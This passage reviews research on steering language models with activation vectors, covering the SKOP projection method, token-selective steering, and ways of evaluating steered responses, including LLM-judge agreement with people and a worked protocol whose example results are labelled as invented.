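Steering can make answers wrong by drawing attention away from the facts in the prompt. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this in query-space steering, which adds a vector $r$ to the queries inside attention heads instead of to the residual stream. If $k_a$ and $k_b$ are the keys of two earlier tokens and $d$ is their length, steering at strength $\lambda$ changes the gap between the tokens' attention scores by

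$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d}}\; r^\top (k_a - k_b)$$

Suppose the token that states a price has an attention score of 3 and 20 unimportant tokens each have a score of 0. The price receives about half of the head's attention. If steering raises the other 20 scores by 1 but leaves the price's score unchanged, the price's share falls to 27%. In one of the paper's examples, a steered model working on a school mathematics problem wrote that the cost of a pizza was missing, although the prompt gave it.

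Luo and colleagues first tried to remove every component of the vector that changes relative attention scores. This protected accuracy but largely eliminated the steering effect, since query-space steering works only by moving attention. Their method, SKOP, blocks one kind of movement. On a sample of ordinary tasks, it finds the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of a head's attention, called the focus set. It then compares the keys of these tokens with those of the remaining tokens and finds the main directions in which they differ. If the columns of $U$ are those directions, the new steering vector is

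$$\tilde r = r - UU^\top r$$

The subtraction removes the components most likely to move attention from the focus set to other tokens. Steering can still move attention within the focus set or among the other tokens. SKOP subtracts these components only in the 20% of heads where the original vector would disturb the focus set most.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first two rows measure the intended behaviour, and the rest measure accuracy on other tasks, averaged over the vectors tested.

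| | Unsteered | CAA | Query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, graded 1 to 4 | 1.94 | 2.79 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 46.1 | 76.8 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.2 | 14.0 | 22.5 | 66.6 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 66.3 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 26.2 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 25.0 |

SKOP kept almost all of the behavioural effect of query steering and restored most of the lost accuracy. The comparison may understate how well the other methods would perform in careful use, because the researchers chose each steering strength to maximise the behaviour and then used the same strength in the accuracy tests. But when they varied the strength, accuracy still fell much faster without SKOP's projection than with it.

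SKOP also helped with long prompts. Luo and colleagues hid facts in long passages and asked the model to retrieve them while steering it to put its answer in quotation marks. With 16,000 tokens of context, retrieval accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 88.2% with SKOP and 72.6% with ordinary query steering. The model used the quotation marks in 71.6% of responses with SKOP and 36.4% with ordinary query steering.

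These are long inputs, not long responses, and the accuracy tests don't grade fluency, so a repetitive or rambling answer could still pass if it reached the right number. The method also doesn't apply directly to vectors added to the residual stream, because those change keys and values as well as queries.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

Another way to limit the damage is to stop pushing when the model already shows the behaviour. Braun and colleagues tested a simple version. At each generation step, they measured how far the activation $h$ had moved from the average negative example $\mu^-$ towards the average positive one:

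$$c = \frac{(h-\mu^-)^\top v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

One way to limit the damage is to skip steering on any token whose activation has $c$ above 1, on a scale where the average negative example has $c = 0$ and the average positive example has $c = 1$. This should help most in long responses, where the text already written may have moved the activations far enough. In Gemma 3 4B, skipping these tokens reduced the damage to summaries but usually weakened control too. Control over readability for the scientific papers weakened most, while sentiment control in the chat summaries was unchanged on average.

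The threshold methods that reduced repetition in Herbster and colleagues' conversations follow the same principle. The evidence on their fluency is weaker, because the measures cover only the first 50 tokens of each response. One method lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, so the measures left out roughly 95% of the longer text. The extra 640 tokens could be useful detail or repeated advice, and a loop that began at token 300 would not change the fluency scores. Measuring fluency over the last 50 tokens in the same way would show whether the text was still fluent at the end.

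## How to evaluate steering over whole responses

The published tests all have limitations. One scores text that the steered model didn't write, others stop after about a hundred tokens, and most rely on an LLM judge whose errors can depend on the steering.

### Scoring fixed continuations

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres et al.) sets four requirements for a test of steering. The test should use open-ended prompts like those the model will face in practice. It should account for the model's confidence in its tokens, because one sampled response can hide a large shift in the probabilities. It should also produce scores that are comparable across behaviours and compare the steered model with an informative baseline.

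Their own pipeline uses 50 open-ended prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote a matching continuation, which shows the target behaviour, and an opposing one. The researchers compute the log-likelihood of every continuation with and without steering. They then rescale these values separately for each model, by the average of the highest value among the opposing continuations and the lowest among the matching ones.

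The final score consists of the average rise in the likelihood of matching continuations and the average fall in the likelihood of opposing ones. It covers only the continuations on which the unsteered model is furthest from the target, so a method gets no credit for examples the model already handled well. The table shows both averages for the hardest 25%, 50% and 75% of continuations in Llama 2 7B Chat. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the outputs of attention heads that a linear probe has linked to truthfulness.

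| Target (method) | Rise, hardest 25% | Rise, 50% | Rise, 75% | Fall, hardest 25% | Fall, 50% | Fall, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (ITI) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Less hallucination (CAA) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| More hallucination (CAA) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Myopia (CAA) | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
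| Corrigibility (CAA) | −0.01 | −0.001 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| Sycophancy (CAA) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

Reporting the effects on true and false answers separately is useful. The vector against hallucination mostly makes false answers less likely and does little to promote true ones, which might be enough for someone who only wants fewer false answers. The sycophancy row measures whether the sycophancy vector makes the model less truthful, not whether it makes the model flatter people. Pres and colleagues tested that vector on truthful and hallucinated sentences and found almost no effect.

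In the myopia row, steering made both kinds of continuation less likely, so the steered model would more often write something else. The score doesn't show whether that would be a different short-sighted answer or nonsense. Because the pipeline relies on teacher forcing, it also can't detect drift, loops or self-correction. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that text from GPT-4 may be unlike anything Llama 2 would write, and that their first requirement is therefore only partly met. They consider this less serious because they compare likelihoods before and after steering, but that comparison still covers only the prefixes that GPT-4 supplied. A smaller problem is that the rescaling depends on two extreme continuations, so one oddly worded sentence can shift every score for that model.

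### AxBench and the harmonic mean

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) grades text that the steered model writes itself. For each model and layer, the benchmark takes 500 concepts, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment", from a public list of sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, the model responds to ten everyday instructions at each of 14 steering strengths, writing up to 128 tokens per response. Five of the instructions are used to choose the strength and the other five to measure the result.

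GPT-4o-mini gives each response three grades from 0 to 2, using a separate prompt for each. The concept grade $C$ covers how well the response includes the concept, the instruction grade $I$ whether it relates to the instruction, and the fluency grade $F$ how well it reads. The researchers had tried a single combined prompt, but the judge tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. The overall score for a response is the harmonic mean:

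$$O = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}, \qquad O = 0 \text{ if any grade is } 0$$

Suppose a response includes the concept well and stays on the subject but is unreadable, so its grades are 2, 2 and 0. The plain average is 1.33, which looks respectable, but the harmonic mean is 0. Raising the fluency grade from 0 to 1 would raise the harmonic mean by 1.5, three times as much as raising it from 1 to 2.

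The benchmark also combines the grades within each response before averaging across responses, and this order matters. Suppose all of a method's responses are fluent, but half are about the concept and ignore the instruction (2, 0, 2), while the other half follow the instruction without the concept (0, 2, 2). Averaging the grades first would give 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. AxBench instead gives each response 0, which is right because none of them both expresses the concept and follows the instruction.

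The table shows the overall scores for the Gemma 2 models, each averaged over two layers. Another language model wrote the prompts as instructions to include the concept.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning of activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
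| Mean difference | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting improved greatly with model size, while ordinary steering barely improved. The linear probe scored low here even though it was nearly the best method for detecting a concept in existing text, which makes it another case of a direction that steers badly despite being good for detection.

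AxBench limits responses to 128 tokens, so it misses breakdowns that happen later. It also tests whether a response includes a named concept, which is easier to define than honesty or care. The instruction prompt has the judge consider only the topic and ignore how informative the response is, so a false answer on the right subject can score 2. The choice among 14 steering strengths is also noisy because it is based on five responses.

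The printed examples give some reason to check individual grades. One strongly steered response to a question about natural selection describes picnics, laughter and gentle breezes. The steering target was positive sentiment, but the response is graded 0 for the concept and 2 for the instruction. The example before it has the same three grades, so the mismatch may be a copying error in the appendix rather than a mistake by the judge.

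### What later benchmarks changed

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many of the features had poor labels. They relabelled features by matching each one's activity to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. They then used repeated cross-validation to choose a strength for each feature, with 20 responses at every setting. On topics from several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still did better, and its score rose too, possibly because the new labels were simpler. An AxBench score therefore depends partly on the list of concepts, so scores from different lists aren't directly comparable.

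In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues made a broader comparison, testing 23 methods on the same two Gemma models with 15 measures, including exam questions, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. They varied the strength of each adjustable method and plotted concept strength against combined side effects. Some steering methods now express a concept more strongly than prompting does, but in both models those methods had greater side effects than prompting when they did so. Among the steering methods, those with trained interventions tended to have the best balance.

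The result depends on how the researchers weight the side effects, so someone who cares only about mathematics might rank the methods differently. Plotting the whole curve is still clearly better than using a single chosen strength, as AxBench does, because a method can then rank first just because its setting happened to suit the scoring rule. Yang and colleagues also found that when the prompts were in other languages, the concept often remained but relevance and fluency fell further, so steering would have seemed to transfer well in a test that measured only the concept.

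### Choosing settings on open text

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, make it cheaper to choose settings on written responses by reducing the number of layers to try. For each layer, they place the training activations on the line that joins the average positive and average negative example, then measure how well the two groups separate:

$$d' = \frac{|\mathrm{mean}(P^+) - \mathrm{mean}(P^-)|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{var}(P^+)+\mathrm{var}(P^-)\right)}}$$

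$P^+$ and $P^-$ are the positions of the two groups on the line, scaled so that their averages are +1 and −1. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, $d'$ is 4. Ranking the layers needs no extra runs of the model because the activations were already collected to build the vector.

The open-text test covered five behaviours in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. Each model wrote its own training examples by responding under opposite system prompts, with 128 pairs per behaviour for training, 32 more for choosing settings and 32 for the final test. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 runs, while trying only the three layers with the highest $d'$ takes 15.

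| How the vector was built | Gain recovered with the top layer | Gain recovered with the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all response tokens | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

These figures are median shares of the improvement at the best layer in the full search. Some cases were much worse than the median. With averaged response tokens, Llama's survival-instinct score rose from 0.23 to 0.50 using the top three layers, compared with 0.76 using the best layer.

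To qualify in the search, a setting must also have more than 28 of its 32 responses graded at least 1 for fluency on the AxBench scale. Without this rule, the search could select strong steering that produces nonsense, which a judge may mistake for hallucination. Behaviour grades run from −5 to 5 for three behaviours, so that a neutral response doesn't receive the same grade as one that shows the opposite behaviour.

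The fluency rule is lenient. A grade of 1 allows noticeable errors, and with only 32 responses, a setting that breaks one response in five would pass about 9% of the time, so a few such settings could pass among the 110. Hundia and colleagues found that most settings broke either hardly any responses or a large majority of them, which makes the exact threshold less important, though they didn't test other thresholds. The rule also doesn't measure relevance or accuracy, so a setting that produces fluent text on the wrong subject can pass.

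They also tried to predict whether steering had succeeded in individual responses by running the unsteered model over the finished text and checking which side of the line its activations fell on. On multiple-choice questions, this worked almost perfectly for three behaviours and hardly at all for the other two. On open text, the results were inconsistent across behaviours, models and ways of building the vector. So activations can help to choose a layer, but someone still has to grade the text.

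### How well LLM judges agree with people

Several groups have compared their judge's grades of steered text with human grades. *MetaSteer* (2026) used 50 outputs and one human annotator. For *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the researchers graded 1,200 continuations themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) checked 100 texts from diffusion language models, which fill in tokens across a whole passage instead of generating them from left to right. Xenos and colleagues compared grades for 296 items. In their paper on the cylindrical hypothesis, Gao and colleagues had an annotator apply the same three labels as the judge.

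| Study | What the judge assessed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *MetaSteer* | Overall outputs | Intraclass correlation about 0.70 |
| Gao and colleagues | Normal, concept-related or corrupted | 94% of labels |
| *Steering Without Breaking* | Sentiment; topic; formality; fluency | 99%; 97%; 89%; 73% |
| Xenos and colleagues | Concept; instruction; fluency | Rank correlation 0.55; 0.55; 0.19 |

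Judges identify topic and sentiment well but are worse at grading quality. In *Steering Without Breaking*, agreement fell to 55% for texts in the middle of the five-point fluency scale. The very low fluency correlation in Xenos and colleagues' study overstates the problem, because people gave 77% of the items the top grade, which leaves little variation to correlate. People were also more lenient than the judges, by 0.33 points on average, and tended to ignore a sentence cut off at the length limit.

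In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, people and the judge agreed adequately on the concept and on fluency, but less on whether the response followed the instruction. In 176 cases, about 15% of the sample, people rated the connection to the instruction as weak and the judge rated it as strong. A judge like this would miss much of the drift away from the user's question. Jørgensen and Hansen found errors in the other direction, where the judge gave a concept score of 0 to a response that clearly contained the concept. Under the harmonic mean, that makes the whole score 0.

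A second LLM judge is a weaker check than it appears, because two judges can share the same blind spots. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) steered the reading level of text by adjusting logits rather than activations. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash each found the intended level in about 85% of the texts and agreed with each other on 83%. Three human annotators, probably working from a smaller sample, found it in 78% of elementary, 63% of intermediate and 73% of advanced texts.

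Judge errors distort a comparison most when steering changes how often they occur. Suppose 20% of responses contain hallucination, both with and without steering. The judge detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary responses, so the unsteered score is 22%. Now suppose steering leaves the true rate at 20% but garbles half of the responses without hallucination, and the judge flags 40% of the garbled ones as hallucination. The steered score is 36%, so steering appears to raise hallucination by 14 points even though the true rate is unchanged. Evaluators should therefore have people check responses from every condition, at the strengths used in the final test, and report their agreement with the judge separately for each condition.

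### Measuring the effect by position

An experimenter can measure how an effect changes over a response by cutting the text into windows of equal length, such as 200 tokens, and having a judge grade them in random order, with the condition and position hidden. Published studies have made similar measurements using natural units. VERS counted doubtful paragraphs by their place in the solution, Xenos and colleagues graded each turn of a conversation, and McKenzie and colleagues graded successive attempts. Grading fixed windows in a single long response extends these methods.

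Judges may need to see the earlier text, because a pronoun or a sarcastic remark can be hard to interpret without it. But a judge that has just read a flattering first paragraph may grade the second as more flattering than it is. Grading a sample of windows both with and without the earlier text would show how much that text affects the grades.

Responses that end early can produce a false trend. Suppose steering makes 60 of 100 responses refuse, and every refusal ends within 100 tokens, while the other 40 responses comply and continue. If you grade only the text that exists, the refusal rate is 60% in the first 100 tokens and 0% in the next 100. The rate falls because the refusals have already ended, but the drop could be mistaken for the steering effect wearing off.

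A finer method looks at individual tokens. After the steered model has finished, the experimenter runs the unsteered model over the same text and records, for each token $y_t$,

$$d_t = \log \pi_u(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_u$ is the steered model. Averaged over many sampled responses, the sum of these differences estimates the sequence-level KL divergence, and a plot of $d_t$ shows where in the text it arises. With greedy decoding, the experimenter can also list the tokens where the unsteered model would have chosen differently. Most of those changes may be harmless changes of wording. To find the ones that matter, the experimenter can put the unsteered token back at one position, let the steered model continue and see whether the behaviour changes.

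This comparison uses the steered model's own text, so it avoids the main weakness of scoring GPT-4's continuations. But it can't show how the unsteered model would continue that text. To test this, the experimenter stops the steered response at a chosen token and generates several continuations under different conditions. Here are invented results for a response stopped at token 200, showing the share of continuations with the behaviour in the next 200 tokens.

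| How the model continues | Share showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Steering continues | 70% |
| Steering stops, and the cache stays as it was | 55% |
| Steering stops, and the unsteered model rebuilds the cache from the text | 50% |
| The response was never steered | 20% |

In this example, the steered words account for 30 points, the altered cache for 5 and the continued steering for 15. Repeating the test at tokens 50 and 500 would show whether these contributions change over the response. Berg and Kaiser rebuilt the cache in this way before asking their model to choose a zone. Applying the method at several positions in a long response combines their test with brief steering.

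### A combined protocol

Suppose a team has a vector that reduces flattery and wants to know whether it still works after several hundred tokens. They use 40 prompts to choose settings and 120 different ones for the final test, all of which call for long feedback on a user's work. Each test prompt gets four sampled responses of up to 600 tokens in each of five conditions:

- no steering;
- a written instruction to be candid;
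- random vectors, added at every generated token;
- brief steering at the last prompt token;
- continuous steering.

That makes 480 responses per condition and 2,400 in all. For a given number of responses, more prompts give a more precise average than more samples per prompt. If $\sigma_p$ is the spread of the effect between prompts and $\sigma_s$ the noise in a single measurement of it, the standard error with $P$ prompts and $S$ samples each is

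$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{PS}}$$

With $\sigma_p = 0.8$ and $\sigma_s = 1.2$, sampling 480 prompts once each gives a standard error of 0.07, and sampling 120 prompts four times each gives 0.09. Repeated sampling is worth the small loss of precision because it shows whether steering works reliably on a prompt or only on some draws. The single response in Pres and colleagues' myopia example couldn't show this. Samples from the same prompt aren't independent, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts.

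The random vectors show what adding any vector of that size would do. The team should use several, because a single one might have an effect by chance. Yang and colleagues make theirs by shuffling the labels on the training examples before computing the mean difference. An and colleagues similarly shuffled the scores that determine which tokens their logit method favours. The shuffling reduced accuracy on reading level by 28 to 46 points, so the original effect wasn't due to a general disturbance of the text.

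The right way to match steering strengths depends on the question. To find out which vector is better, an experimenter can compare them at equal damage. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measure damage as the average KL divergence between the unsteered and steered next-token predictions on neutral sentences. They compare every vector's effect, and that of a random direction, at the same KL value. They also point out that vectors that disturb neutral text equally may not disturb the task equally. And because the KL value measures only next-token predictions, two vectors with the same value could break long responses at different rates.

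To measure how long the effect lasts, the team instead matches brief and continuous steering on their effect in the first 200 tokens, using the tuning prompts. The random vectors have the same norm as the vector in continuous steering. A setting qualifies only if the first and last windows both pass a fluency limit like the one in *Sweep Less, Steer More*.

The judge labels each window as candid, flattering or unusable, and the team counts only candid windows as successes. Because the aim is to reduce flattery, a judge that checked only for flattery would count a page of repeated words as a success. Excluding unusable responses from the total can also mislead. Suppose 240 of 480 steered responses are candid, 160 are flattering and 80 are unusable, while the unsteered model gives 238 candid responses, 237 flattering and 5 unusable. Steering then raises candour from 50% to 60% of usable responses,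 but candour stays at about 50% of all responses.

The team also tests the model on mathematics problems under all five conditions at the same strengths. The model must write out full solutions, because scoring only an answer letter would repeat the format problem that led the team to grade whole responses. Two people also grade 100 windows drawn from every condition and position, without knowing where each window came from.

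The table marks which parts of this design have a published basis.

| Part of the design | Basis |
|---|---|
| Unsteered and prompted controls | Published: Wu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues |
| Random vectors | Published: Yang and colleagues, Sadeghi and Becker |
| Separate prompts for tuning and testing | Published: Wu and colleagues, Hundia and colleagues |
| Fluency limit when choosing settings | Published: Hundia and colleagues; applying it to the last window is a synthesis |
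| Separate label for broken text | Published: Gao and colleagues |
| Capability tests alongside control | Published: Yang and colleagues |
| Matching strengths on the first window | Synthesis |
| Fixed windows within one response | Synthesis, based on scores by paragraph and turn |
| Limits for responses that stop early | Synthesis, based on the usual treatment of missing data |

Suppose the experiment gave these invented results. The first three columns show the share of responses that were candid in each window, counting only responses that reached it.

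| Condition | Tokens 1–200 | 201–400 | 401–600 | Reached token 401 | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60% | 58% | 57% | 95% | 81% |
| Written instruction | 78% | 73% | 67% | 96% | 80% |
| Random vectors | 59% | 56% | 54% | 94% | 77% |
| Brief steering | 79% | 68% | 60% | 95% | 81% |
| Continuous steering | 79% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 70% |

Brief and continuous steering look identical in the first window. Compared with no steering in the same window, the effect of brief steering falls from 19 points to 10 and then to 3 in later windows, and the last figure is within the margin of error. Continuous steering keeps most of its effect but lowers accuracy by 11 points. Random vectors lower it by 4, so roughly a third of the loss might come from adding any vector of that size.

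The early stops make it unclear whether continuous steering beats the written instruction. Only 82% of continuously steered responses reached the last window, and nobody knows how candid the others would have been. The success rate would be 61% if they had all been failures and 79% if they had all been successes. The same calculation gives 54% to 59% without steering and 64% to 68% with the written instruction. Continuous steering therefore beats no steering on either assumption, before allowing for sampling error. To settle the comparison with the written instruction, the team would have to read the responses that stopped early and find out why they stopped.
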